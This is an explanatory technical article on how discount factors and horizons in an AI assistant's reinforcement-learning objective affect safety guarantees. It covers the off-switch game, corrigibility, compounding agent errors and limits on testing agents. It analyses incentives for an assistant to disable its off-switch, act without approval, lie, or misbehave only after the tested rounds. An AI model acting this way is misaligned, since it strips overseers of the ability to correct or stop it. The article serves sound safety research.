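# Discount factors and finite horizons in AI assistants' objectives, and their effect on safety guarantees

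## How a discount factor and a horizon shape an assistant's objective

Reinforcement learning methods train a system, such as an AI assistant, to choose actions by giving it numerical feedback on the results. The theory treats the system as an agent that acts repeatedly and tries to maximize the total feedback. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), sets how much less a result counts toward this total for each step it lies in the future. The horizon, written T, sets how many steps count. Both are often included in a model for mathematical convenience, but they also matter for safety because they affect how far small errors can add up, how much an assistant gains by avoiding shutdown, and how much a harmful act counts if it comes late.

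### The discounted return

Take an assistant that works with a person over many rounds. A round is one cycle in which the assistant observes something, makes a move and, where a person is involved, gets a reply. Number the rounds t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let u_t be the utility of round t, a number for how well that round went. The assistant's objective is then

u_0 + γ·u_1 + γ²·u_2 + … + γ^(T−1)·u_(T−1),

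that is, the sum of γ^t·u_t from t = 0 to T − 1. This sum is the return. Where chance plays a part, the assistant maximises the expected return, the average over everything that might happen. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an objective of this form both to an assistant and to the human who oversees it.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a utility of 10 counts as 9 after one round, 8.1 after two and about 3.5 after ten. An agent with a higher γ is more patient, meaning more willing to give up utility now for more later. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic and considers only the present round. Discounting also gives an agent a reason to reach its goal sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent with γ = 0.99 earns a reward of 1 on reaching its goal. The reward counts as 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it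 takes 17.

How much weight does the objective hand out altogether? Suppose every round has utility 1, and call the total S:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1).

Multiply both sides by γ and subtract the result from S. Every term cancels except the first and the last, which leaves (1 − γ)·S = 1 − γ^T. So, for γ below 1,

S = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

As T grows, γ^T shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − γ). That limit is the effective horizon, the total weight of an endless discounted stream.

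| γ | T | Total weight | Limit with no horizon | Share of the endless weight that T cuts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63.4 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9.6 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10.0 | 10 | less than 0.01% |

The shorter of T and 1/(1 − γ) roughly determines how many rounds matter to the objective. With γ = 0.99 and T = 10, discounting hardly matters, and the total weight on the rounds is close to 10. With γ = 0.9 and T = 100, removing the horizon would barely change the total.

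Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give 1/(1 − γ) steps as a rule of thumb for how far ahead an agent optimises. Without a horizon, the weight from round t onwards is γ^t + γ^(t+1) + … = γ^t/(1 − γ). The total weight is 1/(1 − γ), so the share beyond the first t rounds is γ^t. For γ = 0.99, the rule of thumb gives 100 steps, but more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the first 100 rounds, and the share drops below 1% only after 459 rounds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the term "ε-effective horizon" for this stricter measure, the number of rounds needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the weight. The two measures can differ several times over, so it helps to check which one a paper uses.

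Raising γ can make an option more attractive at first and then less attractive. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of an agent at a fork, where the right-hand branch yields rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's return is 50γ − 50γ², which is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and 4.5 again at γ = 0.9. A very impatient agent gives the gain little weight, and a very patient one gives the loss nearly as much weight as the gain, so only agents in between find the branch attractive. Temptations with a delayed penalty often have this shape, which is a reason to distrust any general claim that patience makes an agent behave better or worse.

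### The discount factor as a chance of survival

γ can also be interpreted without any time preference, as the probability that the interaction continues after each round rather than stopping for good. Round t takes place only if the interaction continued after each of the t earlier rounds, which has probability γ^t. The expected undiscounted sum of utilities is therefore the sum of γ^t·u_t, which is the discounted return. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) prove this equivalence in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* and trace it to work from 1970. Under this interpretation, the effective horizon is the expected number of rounds.

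They also point out that the equivalence holds only in expectation. At γ = 0.9 and a utility of 1 per round, the discounted return of an endless interaction is always 10. When the interaction instead ends at random, the return averages 10, but one interaction in ten stops after a single round and more than one in eight lasts for twenty or longer. The average may be enough for an ordinary task, but the spread also matters for rare disasters.

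The survival reading also holds only if the risk of ending is constant, known to the agent and outside its influence. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that uncertainty about the risk leads to a different discount curve. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that a fixed γ is the wrong description if the ending depends on what the agent does. Conversations are an example, since their length depends partly on the chatbot's own decisions, as Murphy observes. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), an outside party may stop the agent as its mistakes accumulate, so the chance of continuing depends on the agent's past behaviour.

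If γ is read as the probability that the assistant keeps running for another step, then γ can depend on what the assistant does. A human-controlled off-switch is a clear example. People press it because of something the assistant did, and an assistant that disables it raises its own γ.

### Fading out and cutting off

Discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rounds without ever reaching zero, while a horizon removes all weight from rounds beyond it. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the last round that counts still has a weight of 0.37, and the round after it has none.

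The two devices also lead to different behaviour. Suppose an assistant can earn 1 per round by routine work, or spend one round building a tool, earning nothing in that round and 1.25 in each round afterwards. With a finite horizon, no discounting and n rounds left, building yields 1.25·(n − 1) and routine work yields n. Building is better if more than five rounds remain and worse if fewer do, so the assistant should build the tool early on but not near the end. With a discount factor γ and no horizon, building yields 1.25·γ/(1 − γ) and routine work yields 1/(1 − γ), so building is better whenever γ exceeds 0.8. This condition is the same in every round because there are always infinitely many rounds left, discounted in the same way.

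A fixed horizon thus makes the best move depend on how many rounds are left. In the last round, the assistant has the same objective as a myopic agent, whatever its γ, because nothing after that round counts.

A finite T allows γ = 1. If no round can yield more than some amount B, then T rounds cannot yield more than T·B, so the return stays finite. With no horizon and γ = 1, a policy that earns 1 per round and a policy that earns 2 per round both have an infinite return, so the objective cannot rank them. Some researchers switch to the long-run average reward instead. Others keep γ below 1, which also reduces estimation errors. The return from any round equals that round's utility plus γ times the return from the next, so an estimate of the next return that is off by 1 makes the present estimate off by only γ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the strong convergence guarantees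 of the standard solution methods to this reduction.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) counts the lack of discounting as an advantage when the task has a known end, because the agent has no built-in bias towards short-term reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all language model training sets γ = 1. Still, neither a discount factor nor a finite horizon gives a neutral default. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every horizon, fixed or effective, some task needs a longer one.

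### What counts as a round

How far ahead an assistant looks with a given γ depends on how long each round lasts. In Murphy's example, a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds with γ = 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 rounds, or two seconds. An assistant that acts once a day with the same γ has an effective horizon of 20 days.

Changing the length of a round requires changing the discount factor γ as well. Tallec and colleagues' rule is to replace γ with γ^δ when a round shrinks to a fraction δ of its old length. If γ stays the same, shortening the rounds makes the agent more short-sighted in real time.

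For language models, a training step can be defined in more than one way. *SeeUPO* (2026) distinguishes training in which each step is a single token (a word fragment) from training in which each step is a complete reply. If each step is a reply, a task with only one reply has one step and γ has no effect, whereas the same task may take thousands of steps if each is a token. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of step, with γ = 0.95 per turn and γ = 1 per token. For replies of 200 tokens, a γ of about 0.9997 per token would match the discount of 0.95 per turn. A γ of 0.95 per token would multiply the weight of the next turn by 0.000035, which would make the agent effectively myopic.

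Rounds may not have a fixed length. De Asis and Sutton (2024) observe in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms assume they do, but a person may answer an assistant in two seconds or after a weekend. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about a hundred rounds, so a theorem about an assistant with that discount factor could cover a paragraph of text if the rounds are tokens, or several months of delegated work if they are tasks.

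### Returns and safety properties

Later gains in a return can make up for earlier losses, but some requirements forbid a bad event outright. Computer scientists call such a requirement a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines it as a property for which every program run that breaks it has an identifiable point where the bad event happens, and no continuation can repair it. One of the paper's examples is the rule that two processes must never be in a protected section of code at the same time. For an assistant, the bad event, or violation, might be acting without approval or disabling the off-switch.

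Suppose two assistants each run for 100 rounds without discounting. The first waits for approval every time and earns 1 per round. The second stops asking at the start, incurs a single penalty of 20, and earns 1.5 per round because it no longer waits. The second assistant permanently breaks the safety property, yet its return is 130 and the first assistant's is 100.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares requiring that an agent be very likely to have survived at every point in time with requiring only that the discounted average of those probabilities be high. Discounting widens the gap between the two standards. An agent that is certain to survive until round m and certain to be gone from then on has a discounted average of 1 − γ^m, which is 99.3% for γ = 0.99 and m = 500. It would pass a 99% requirement on the average even though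 it is certain to be destroyed. Unlike the discounted average, the lifetime failure probability, which is the undiscounted chance that at least one violation ever happens, tracks a safety property.

### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

The safety property that comes up most often in work on assistants is corrigibility, which concerns human control. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with whatever its makers see as a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist being shut down or altered. The system should not prevent people from pressing a shutdown button or manipulate them into pressing it. Nayebi restates the idea as five requirements: the system must shut down when asked, not interfere when others want to press the button, not press it or cause others to press it, build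 only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its assigned goal. *Corrigibility* offered no design that met all its criteria, and MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the institute's announcement of the work, described the problem as wide open.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that has a plan but is unsure of the plan's value to a human. The robot can carry out the plan and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human either approve the plan or switch it off. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6 if the human judges correctly, since the human approves the good plan and stops the bad one. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave the switch working. That reason weakens as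 the human becomes less reliable, and in this example acting at once does better if the human decides wrongly more than 40% of the time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds cases where an assistant with private information does best by not waiting, even when the human is perfectly rational.

This game lasts one round (T = 1), so the return is just u_0, γ has no effect, and the robot has no later rounds for which it might want to stay switched on. Once the game repeats, both γ and T matter, and researchers have drawn four conclusions about them. Some argue that discounting makes safety guarantees provable over many rounds, because it keeps the total of many small errors finite. Others argue that a low γ is itself a protection, since an agent that gives the future little weight gains little by resisting shutdown. Critics answer that discounting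 also gives late harms almost no weight, so an assistant can score well on its objective and still do something terrible in round 500. A fourth group takes safety out of the discounted sum and imposes it as a separate requirement that no amount of utility can override.

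## The case for discounting: it keeps small errors from adding up without limit

Developers can test how far an assistant goes wrong in one round, but they want a guarantee about everything it will do. Suppose their tests establish that its estimate of a round's utility is never off by more than 0.01. Errors in the same direction could still add up to 1 after 100 rounds and to 100 after 10,000. Over an unlimited number of rounds the total has no limit, so an assistant could pass every per-round test and still prefer a bad policy to a good one by any margin. The main argument for discounting is that a discount factor below 1, like a finite horizon, limits the total error when the error in each round is bounded.

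### Errors in judging a round

Suppose the assistant's learned estimate of a round's utility never differs from the true utility by more than ε, the model error. For any given course of events, the learned return then differs from the true return by at most ε times the total weight of the rounds:

ε·(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

With no horizon, an error of at most ε per round can shift the discounted return by at most ε/(1 − γ). An error of 0.01 per round can shift it by at most 1 when γ = 0.99 and 10 when γ = 0.999. Nayebi uses this bound to extend a guarantee about one round of the off-switch game to many rounds. An assistant that picks the policy with the highest learned return can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the one it rejects.

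These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of discounting. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return equals the effective horizon, which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The error is 1% of that maximum in both cases, because discounting shrinks both by the same factor. A lower γ helps when the error is weighed against something of fixed size. For example, a one-off penalty of 5 for disabling the off-switch outweighs the accumulated error at γ = 0.99, even if that error is doubled, but not at γ = 0.999.

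Discounting also lets a planner ignore the distant future at a known price. If R is the most that any round can yield, the rounds from T onwards contribute at most R times their total weight:

γ^T·R/(1 − γ).

If the reward per round is at most R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound γⁿR/(1 − γ) on the total discounted reward after the first n rounds falls below 0.01 at n = 917. With γ = 0.999, this takes 11,508 rounds. A planner can therefore choose an acceptable error in advance and calculate over finitely many rounds instead of infinitely many. This bound gives no such cut-off at γ = 1.

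### Errors in predicting what happens next

An assistant that plans ahead must also predict the results of its actions. Mistakes in these predictions do more harm, because a wrong prediction about the next state can distort the estimate for every later round.

The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on how agents explore. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it for utilities between 0 and 1. For each possible next state, take the gap between its predicted and its true probability, and add up the gaps. Let ε_P be the largest such total. The bound then follows in three steps:

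1. A total gap of ε_P means that the model has put ε_P/2 of the probability in the wrong place. The sum counts each misplaced share twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus.
2. The return from the next state onwards lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Misplacing ε_P/2 of the probability therefore distorts the present estimate by at most γ·ε_P/(2(1 − γ)).
3. The model can make the same mistake in every round, and adding up the discounted rounds multiplies the distortion by another 1/(1 − γ).

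The result is γ·ε_P/(2(1 − γ)²), which grows with the square of the effective horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that measures the model's error over its training data instead of in the worst case, and it also grows with the square of the effective horizon.

Lobel and Parr show that this bound is far too pessimistic when γ is high. Step 3 adds a new share of misplaced probability every round, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the predicted and true futures still overlap. After t rounds the overlap is at least (1 − ε_P/2)^t, which for ε_P = 0.01 is 61% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 1,000. When the utilities are correct, this gives a bound of 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2)), and they construct a case that reaches it exactly.

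| γ | Largest possible return | Utility error of 0.01 per round | Prediction error of 0.01, original lemma | Prediction error of 0.01, tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 4,995 | 833 |

At γ = 0.999 the original lemma allows an error of five times the largest possible return, so it rules out nothing. The tight bound is still informative, but under it the possible damage from the same prediction error rises from 4% to 33% to 83% of the largest return as γ increases. Discounting therefore limits the damage a faulty model of the world can do, even relative to the largest possible return.

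In Lobel and Parr's extreme case, a state gives a reward of 1 in every round forever, but a faulty model adds a 0.5% chance per round of moving to a state that gives 0 forever. This would completely mislead an agent that maximised the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum, since the true average is 1 and the model's average is 0. Any chance above zero would produce the same error. With γ = 0.99, the 0.5% error lowers the estimated discounted sum by about a third.

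### When a lower γ gives a better plan

In that example, the faulty model behaves like a correct one with a lower discount factor, which follows from interpreting γ as a chance of survival. Conversely, if a model leaves out a risk, planning with a lower γ can account for it.

Suppose an assistant's objective has γ = 0.99, and it can either collect 10 now or start a project that pays 20 after 30 rounds. The assistant's model assumes the project is certain to succeed, but the project actually has a 3% chance of collapsing in each round. The assistant therefore values the project at 20·0.99^30 = 14.8 and starts it, although its true value is 5.9. If the assistant had planned with γ = 0.96 and the same faulty model, it would have valued the project at 5.9 and taken the 10. The lower γ corrects the error because it is about equal to 0.99 multiplied by the project's 0.97 chance of surviving each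 round.

A lower γ thus helps when the model's errors grow with distance and tend to be optimistic. Optimism is a reasonable worry because a planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, and so tends to find plans that the model overrates. But if the project is sound, the cautious assistant gives up 4.8 without any benefit. A lower γ also gives less weight to all distant forecasts, including accurate forecasts of harm, so the objective penalizes late violations less.

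Training provides a related reason to discount. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that a correct early move can receive a bad final score because of a later mistake, and that the resulting noise in the training signal can grow exponentially with the number of turns. Discounting would reduce this noise by giving distant outcomes less weight. Jiang and colleagues instead keep γ = 1 and pool moves that express the same intent, so developers have other remedies.

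### Imitation and the squared horizon

Researchers have long worried about accumulating error in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats each action as a separate prediction problem. A slightly inaccurate copy can drift into situations that the expert never met, where it has no example to follow.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. If the learner errs with probability ε in each round, its first error falls in round t with probability ε(1 − ε)^t. If it never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t rounds. The expected loss is then roughly εT²/2 while εT is small. With ε = 0.0001, that is about 0.5 over 100 rounds and 48 over 1,000, so a task ten times as long has nearly a hundred times the expected loss. Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this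 order in 2010. The 2020 paper shows that no learning method can avoid it without further assumptions, even if the learner can interact with the environment during training.

Much of the later work looks for assumptions that avoid this quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe the best-known remedy, the 2011 algorithm DAgger. The learner acts, and the expert marks the right move in every situation the learner reaches, including those it reached by mistake. The loss then grows as μT, where μ is the most that one wrong move can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover with little loss, the total grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong move can ruin the rest of the run, μ can be as large as T, and the loss can again grow as T². For an assistant, writing a clumsy draft has a small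 μ, while deleting a set of backups has a large one, as do most of the events that safety properties forbid.

Foster and colleagues also show that a different training loss can remove the growth with the square of T without a live expert. The classic analysis counts mismatched moves, whereas they analyse the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner for giving the expert's actual move a low probability. They also bound how far the copy departs from the expert over whole runs instead of round by round. For a deterministic expert and a learner that applies one rule in all rounds, the lost payoff grows in proportion to T when the payoff in each round can be as high as 1, but does not grow with T when the total payoff has a fixed cap. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the total payoff scaled in this way, the gap between copy and expert stayed level or shrank slightly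 as the runs got longer.

The result requires the set of rules that the learner can represent to include the expert's, and quadratic growth can return if the expert acts partly at random. Still, it weakens the claim that error must compound unless γ is low. Error can still grow in proportion to T, which is much slower than quadratic growth but has no limit over an endless run.

### Do errors compound in language-model agents?

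A common argument about language-model agents is a simpler version of the same idea. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes T steps with probability p^T. Its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps if p = 0.99, and at 693 steps if p = 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation and then tests the assumption that accuracy stays constant.

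Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common five-letter words, then showed them one word per turn and asked for the running total. Because the models had both the facts and the plan, they could fail only in carrying out the plan. Without intermediate reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, including very large models that were almost perfect after an error-free history.

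Errors in these models therefore made further errors more likely, so accuracy fell faster than p^T. However, versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test that presented many words in a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432. If accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and noticing and correcting a mistake earned no credit in the test.

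Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on four artificial tasks in 10,664 runs. The curve p^T, which assumes a constant chance p of success at each of T steps, fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the most agent-like task, models followed a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at each one. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with chains of two and four links, 67% of the time with eight, and 27% with sixteen. A constant p that gives 67% at eight links would give 82% at four and 45% at sixteen, so the actual decline starts later and is then faster. Across long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake. But the tasks were built so that a single mistake makes the final answer wrong, and a model like GPT-4o-mini is a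 poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

Recovery is more common in realistic settings. *When to Intervene?* (2026) followed 1,202 errors that agents made while operating a desktop computer, and the agents corrected 54.8% of them on their own, typically within two steps. In web tasks they recovered from 32.8% of 201 errors. Smaller models do worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later repaired 18.74% of its faulty steps in tests of multi-turn tool use. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) injected faults into the computation and found that agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of the malformed tool calls that followed. They did so by noticing that the environment had not changed or by checking the call against the tool's description. This fits a conclusion in the survey *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) that models do not reliably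 correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

Repairing errors at a constant rate slows their compounding but doesn't stop it. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs 54.8% of its errors, regardless of when they occur. Its rate of lasting errors is then 0.45% per step, and its chance of success falls to one half after about 153 steps instead of 69. Success still falls exponentially, and the curve would flatten only if the risk of failure per step fell as the task went on.

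Researchers dispute whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a task takes a human. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. If so, the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis found that a statistical model in which the risk falls during the task fitted every agent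 better.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such curves cannot show whether risk falls within a task. If half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk per step and the other half a constant 10%, the average risk starts at 5.5%. After 50 steps, almost all the surviving runs are on the lower-risk tasks, so the average has dropped to 1.1% even though the risk is constant in every task.

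Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If the risk is constant within a task, two successful runs in a row are as likely as one successful run of a task twice as long, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks. If the risk falls as a task goes on, the single task with the same chance of success is more than twice as long, and if the risk rises, it is less than twice as long. Applied to METR's public data, the method gave no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in the first data release, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the results suggested rising risk when Zhao compared runs launched at different times. The results from the second release were less clear. The same comparison suggested rising risk for three of five models, but for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

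The method assumes that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. But the data would look the same if long tasks were harder per minute from the start. So the measurements do not establish p^T as a law, nor do they show that agents overcome their errors. Agents from 2025 and 2026 repair many mistakes, but their chance of success still falls as tasks get longer, which is enough to support the worry behind discounting.

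### Checking an agent over a finite horizon

A finite horizon, unlike a discount factor, also lets a tester check an agent by running it. Nayebi proves that without a horizon, no program can correctly determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop, which no program can answer in every case. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P in the background, does nothing else while P runs, and disables its off-switch if P stops. A checker that worked for every agent would therefore reveal whether P stops, so no such checker can exist.

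The theorem rules out a checker that works for all agents, but developers may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe if they build it with such a proof in mind. Discounting does not avoid the theorem, because a violation in round one million still counts in full when the question is whether the agent ever commits one. At γ = 0.99, a tester can estimate the return to within 0.01 from the first 917 rounds, but cannot tell from them whether the agent will disable its off-switch in round 918.

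Nayebi therefore limits the question to whether the agent misbehaves within a fixed number of steps. The tester runs the agent many times in simulation, records 1 for each run with a violation and 0 for each run without one, and adds random noise to protect the privacy of the data. If the average is below 1/4, the tester declares the agent safe. The running time grows only moderately with the size of the agent and the number of steps.

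This test establishes a much weaker result than the one stated. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one whose probability of misbehaving within the horizon is exactly zero. But an agent that disables its off-switch in one run out of ten would average about 0.1, and with enough runs it would pass almost every time. The test can separate agents that never misbehave from agents that misbehave in well over a quarter of runs.

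A stricter threshold would narrow the gap, but no fast test of this kind is likely to close it. An agent could guess a random solution to a logic puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is right. Its probability of misbehaving would then be zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast test for zero would therefore also quickly determine whether a given puzzle of this kind has a solution, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

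Sampling can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction q of runs, the chance that N independent runs are all clean is (1 − q)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N. After N clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/N. The limit is about 3% after 100 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. An agent that fails 0.1% of the time would misbehave about 1,000 times in a million deployments. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean runs, under conditions that match real use.

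The ceiling also applies only to runs as long as those tested. Suppose the 3,000 clean runs lasted 100 rounds each. If the risk is the same in every round, it is at most about one in 100,000 per round, and the chance of a violation over 10,000 rounds is at most about 10%. If the risk rises with time, as it did in Mittal's long runs, that chance could be much higher. For example, an agent that always behaved well for 100 rounds and then disabled its off-switch would have passed all 3,000 runs.

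## A guarantee tested: the multi-round off-switch game

Nayebi's main theorem aims to prove a guarantee that extends beyond the kinds of runs a developer has already tested. For an assistant that plays the off-switch game for T rounds with discount factor γ, it puts an upper limit on the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or takes a high-impact step. The limit depends on the model error and on the control error, which is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best achievable return. Few discounted guarantees for an assistant are this explicit, so the theorem is a good case for checking what discounting contributes.

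As stated, the theorem applies only to assistants that weight the next round less than a tenth as much as the present one. A change to the proof extends it to patient assistants but requires much larger safety weights. Even then, for a fixed number of rounds, the limit on violations gets weaker the more the assistant discounts.

### The game and its five utilities

In each round, the assistant and the human separately observe a world that neither sees completely. The assistant may send a message before it makes one of the three moves from the one-round game: acting without asking, waiting for approval or switching itself off. Shutdown is permanent. The assistant can create other agents, and Nayebi stipulates that these inherit its utilities.

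The single-round version comes from Garber and colleagues, and one of their examples shows why an assistant might act without waiting for approval. A person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. Legacy code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Modern code is worth −5 on the old system, because it crashes it, and +5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always waits and cannot report what it knows, the person does best by approving only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code.

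If the assistant can truthfully say which code it has, waiting is worth 2, because the person then approves exactly the two good combinations. Nayebi's game includes such messages, and the assistant earns utility for waiting and for telling the truth, whether or not doing so helps with the task. *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that, unlike the assistant in the original off-switch game, Nayebi's needs no uncertainty about human preferences to leave the switch alone.

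The assistant's utility in a round is a weighted sum of five scores:

| Score | Value in one round | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off | α1 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off-switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 if it is not | α2 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | α3 |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of side measures stays as it would have been without the assistant's move, down to −1 | α4 |
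| Task | anything from −B to B | α5 |

The weights must decrease from α1 to α5, but the order alone does not stop a large task gain from outweighing a lie. Nayebi therefore also requires three margins to be positive:

- Δ1 = 2α1 − 2α3 − α4 − 2Bα5
- Δ2 = 2α3 − α4 − 2Bα5
- Δ3 = c·α4 − 2Bα5

Here c is the size of the mildest possible impact penalty, which is at most 1. Each margin is the least that an assistant gains within one round by replacing a bad move with a good one. Δ1 is the lower bound on what an assistant gets by waiting, α1 − α3 − α4 − Bα5, minus the upper bound on what it gets by acting unasked, −α1 + α3 + Bα5. Similarly, Δ2 is the gain from replacing a lie with the truth, and Δ3 is the gain from avoiding a high-impact step. Switch access needs no margin, because in Nayebi's model waiting never disables the switch.

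With B = 1, c = 1 and weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the margins are 3, 3 and 1. However the task turns out, acting unasked yields at most −3 and waiting yields at least 0.

In a single round, the probability of a violation is at most

(control error + 4·model error)·(1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3).

With these weights, a model error of 0.01 and perfect planning, that is 6.7%.

### The bound for many rounds and its proof

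For T rounds, Nayebi's limit on the probability of at least one violation is

ε_γ · C_Δ · (1 + γ^(−1) + γ^(−2) + … + γ^(−(T−1))).

The first factor collects the errors:

ε_γ = control error + 4·(model error)/(1 − γ).

The second factor is the sum of 1/(Δ_j − ε_0) over the three margins. Here ε_0 = 2B_max·γ/(1 − γ) is the largest difference that later rounds can make to discounted utility, and B_max = α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + Bα5 is the largest absolute value of a round's utility. The theorem requires every margin to exceed ε_0. If both errors are zero, the assistant never commits a violation.

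The proof changes one move and compares the returns:

1. Suppose the assistant acts unasked in round t with probability P. Replace that move with waiting, and leave the assistant's decision rule unchanged in all other rounds.
2. Each replacement gains at least Δ1 in round t, so the average gain in that round is at least P·Δ1.
3. The replacement may also lead to a different future. In the worst case, every later round falls from B_max to −B_max. Measured from round t, this costs at most 2B_max·(γ + γ² + …), which is ε_0.
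4. The two policies differ only after a bad move, so the later loss also occurs with probability at most P. The return therefore improves by at least γ^t·P·(Δ1 − ε_0).
5. The errors limit how much any such change can improve the return to ε_γ. Dividing by γ^t gives P ≤ ε_γ/(γ^t·(Δ1 − ε_0)).
6. The same argument works for lies with Δ2 and for high-impact steps with Δ3. Adding up the three kinds of violation over all rounds gives the bound.

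Two equations in Nayebi's proof omit the probability P from the later loss in step 4, but the inequality drawn from them includes it, and the argument in step 4 supports that inequality. The proof also overcounts the model error. Nayebi defines the control error in terms of true utility, so it already includes any harm from a wrong model. If a developer instead measures how well the assistant plans with its learned utility, the model error contributes 2/(1 − γ) times its size, rather than 4/(1 − γ). The bound still holds with the extra factor, but it is looser than necessary.

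A third discrepancy matters more in practice. Nayebi's abstract describes scores that the assistant has learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average over data, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. Suppose the learned deference score is wrong by 2 in one situation in a million and correct in all others. Its mean-squared error is 0.000004, but its largest error is 2, which is enough to make acting unasked look as good as waiting in that one situation.

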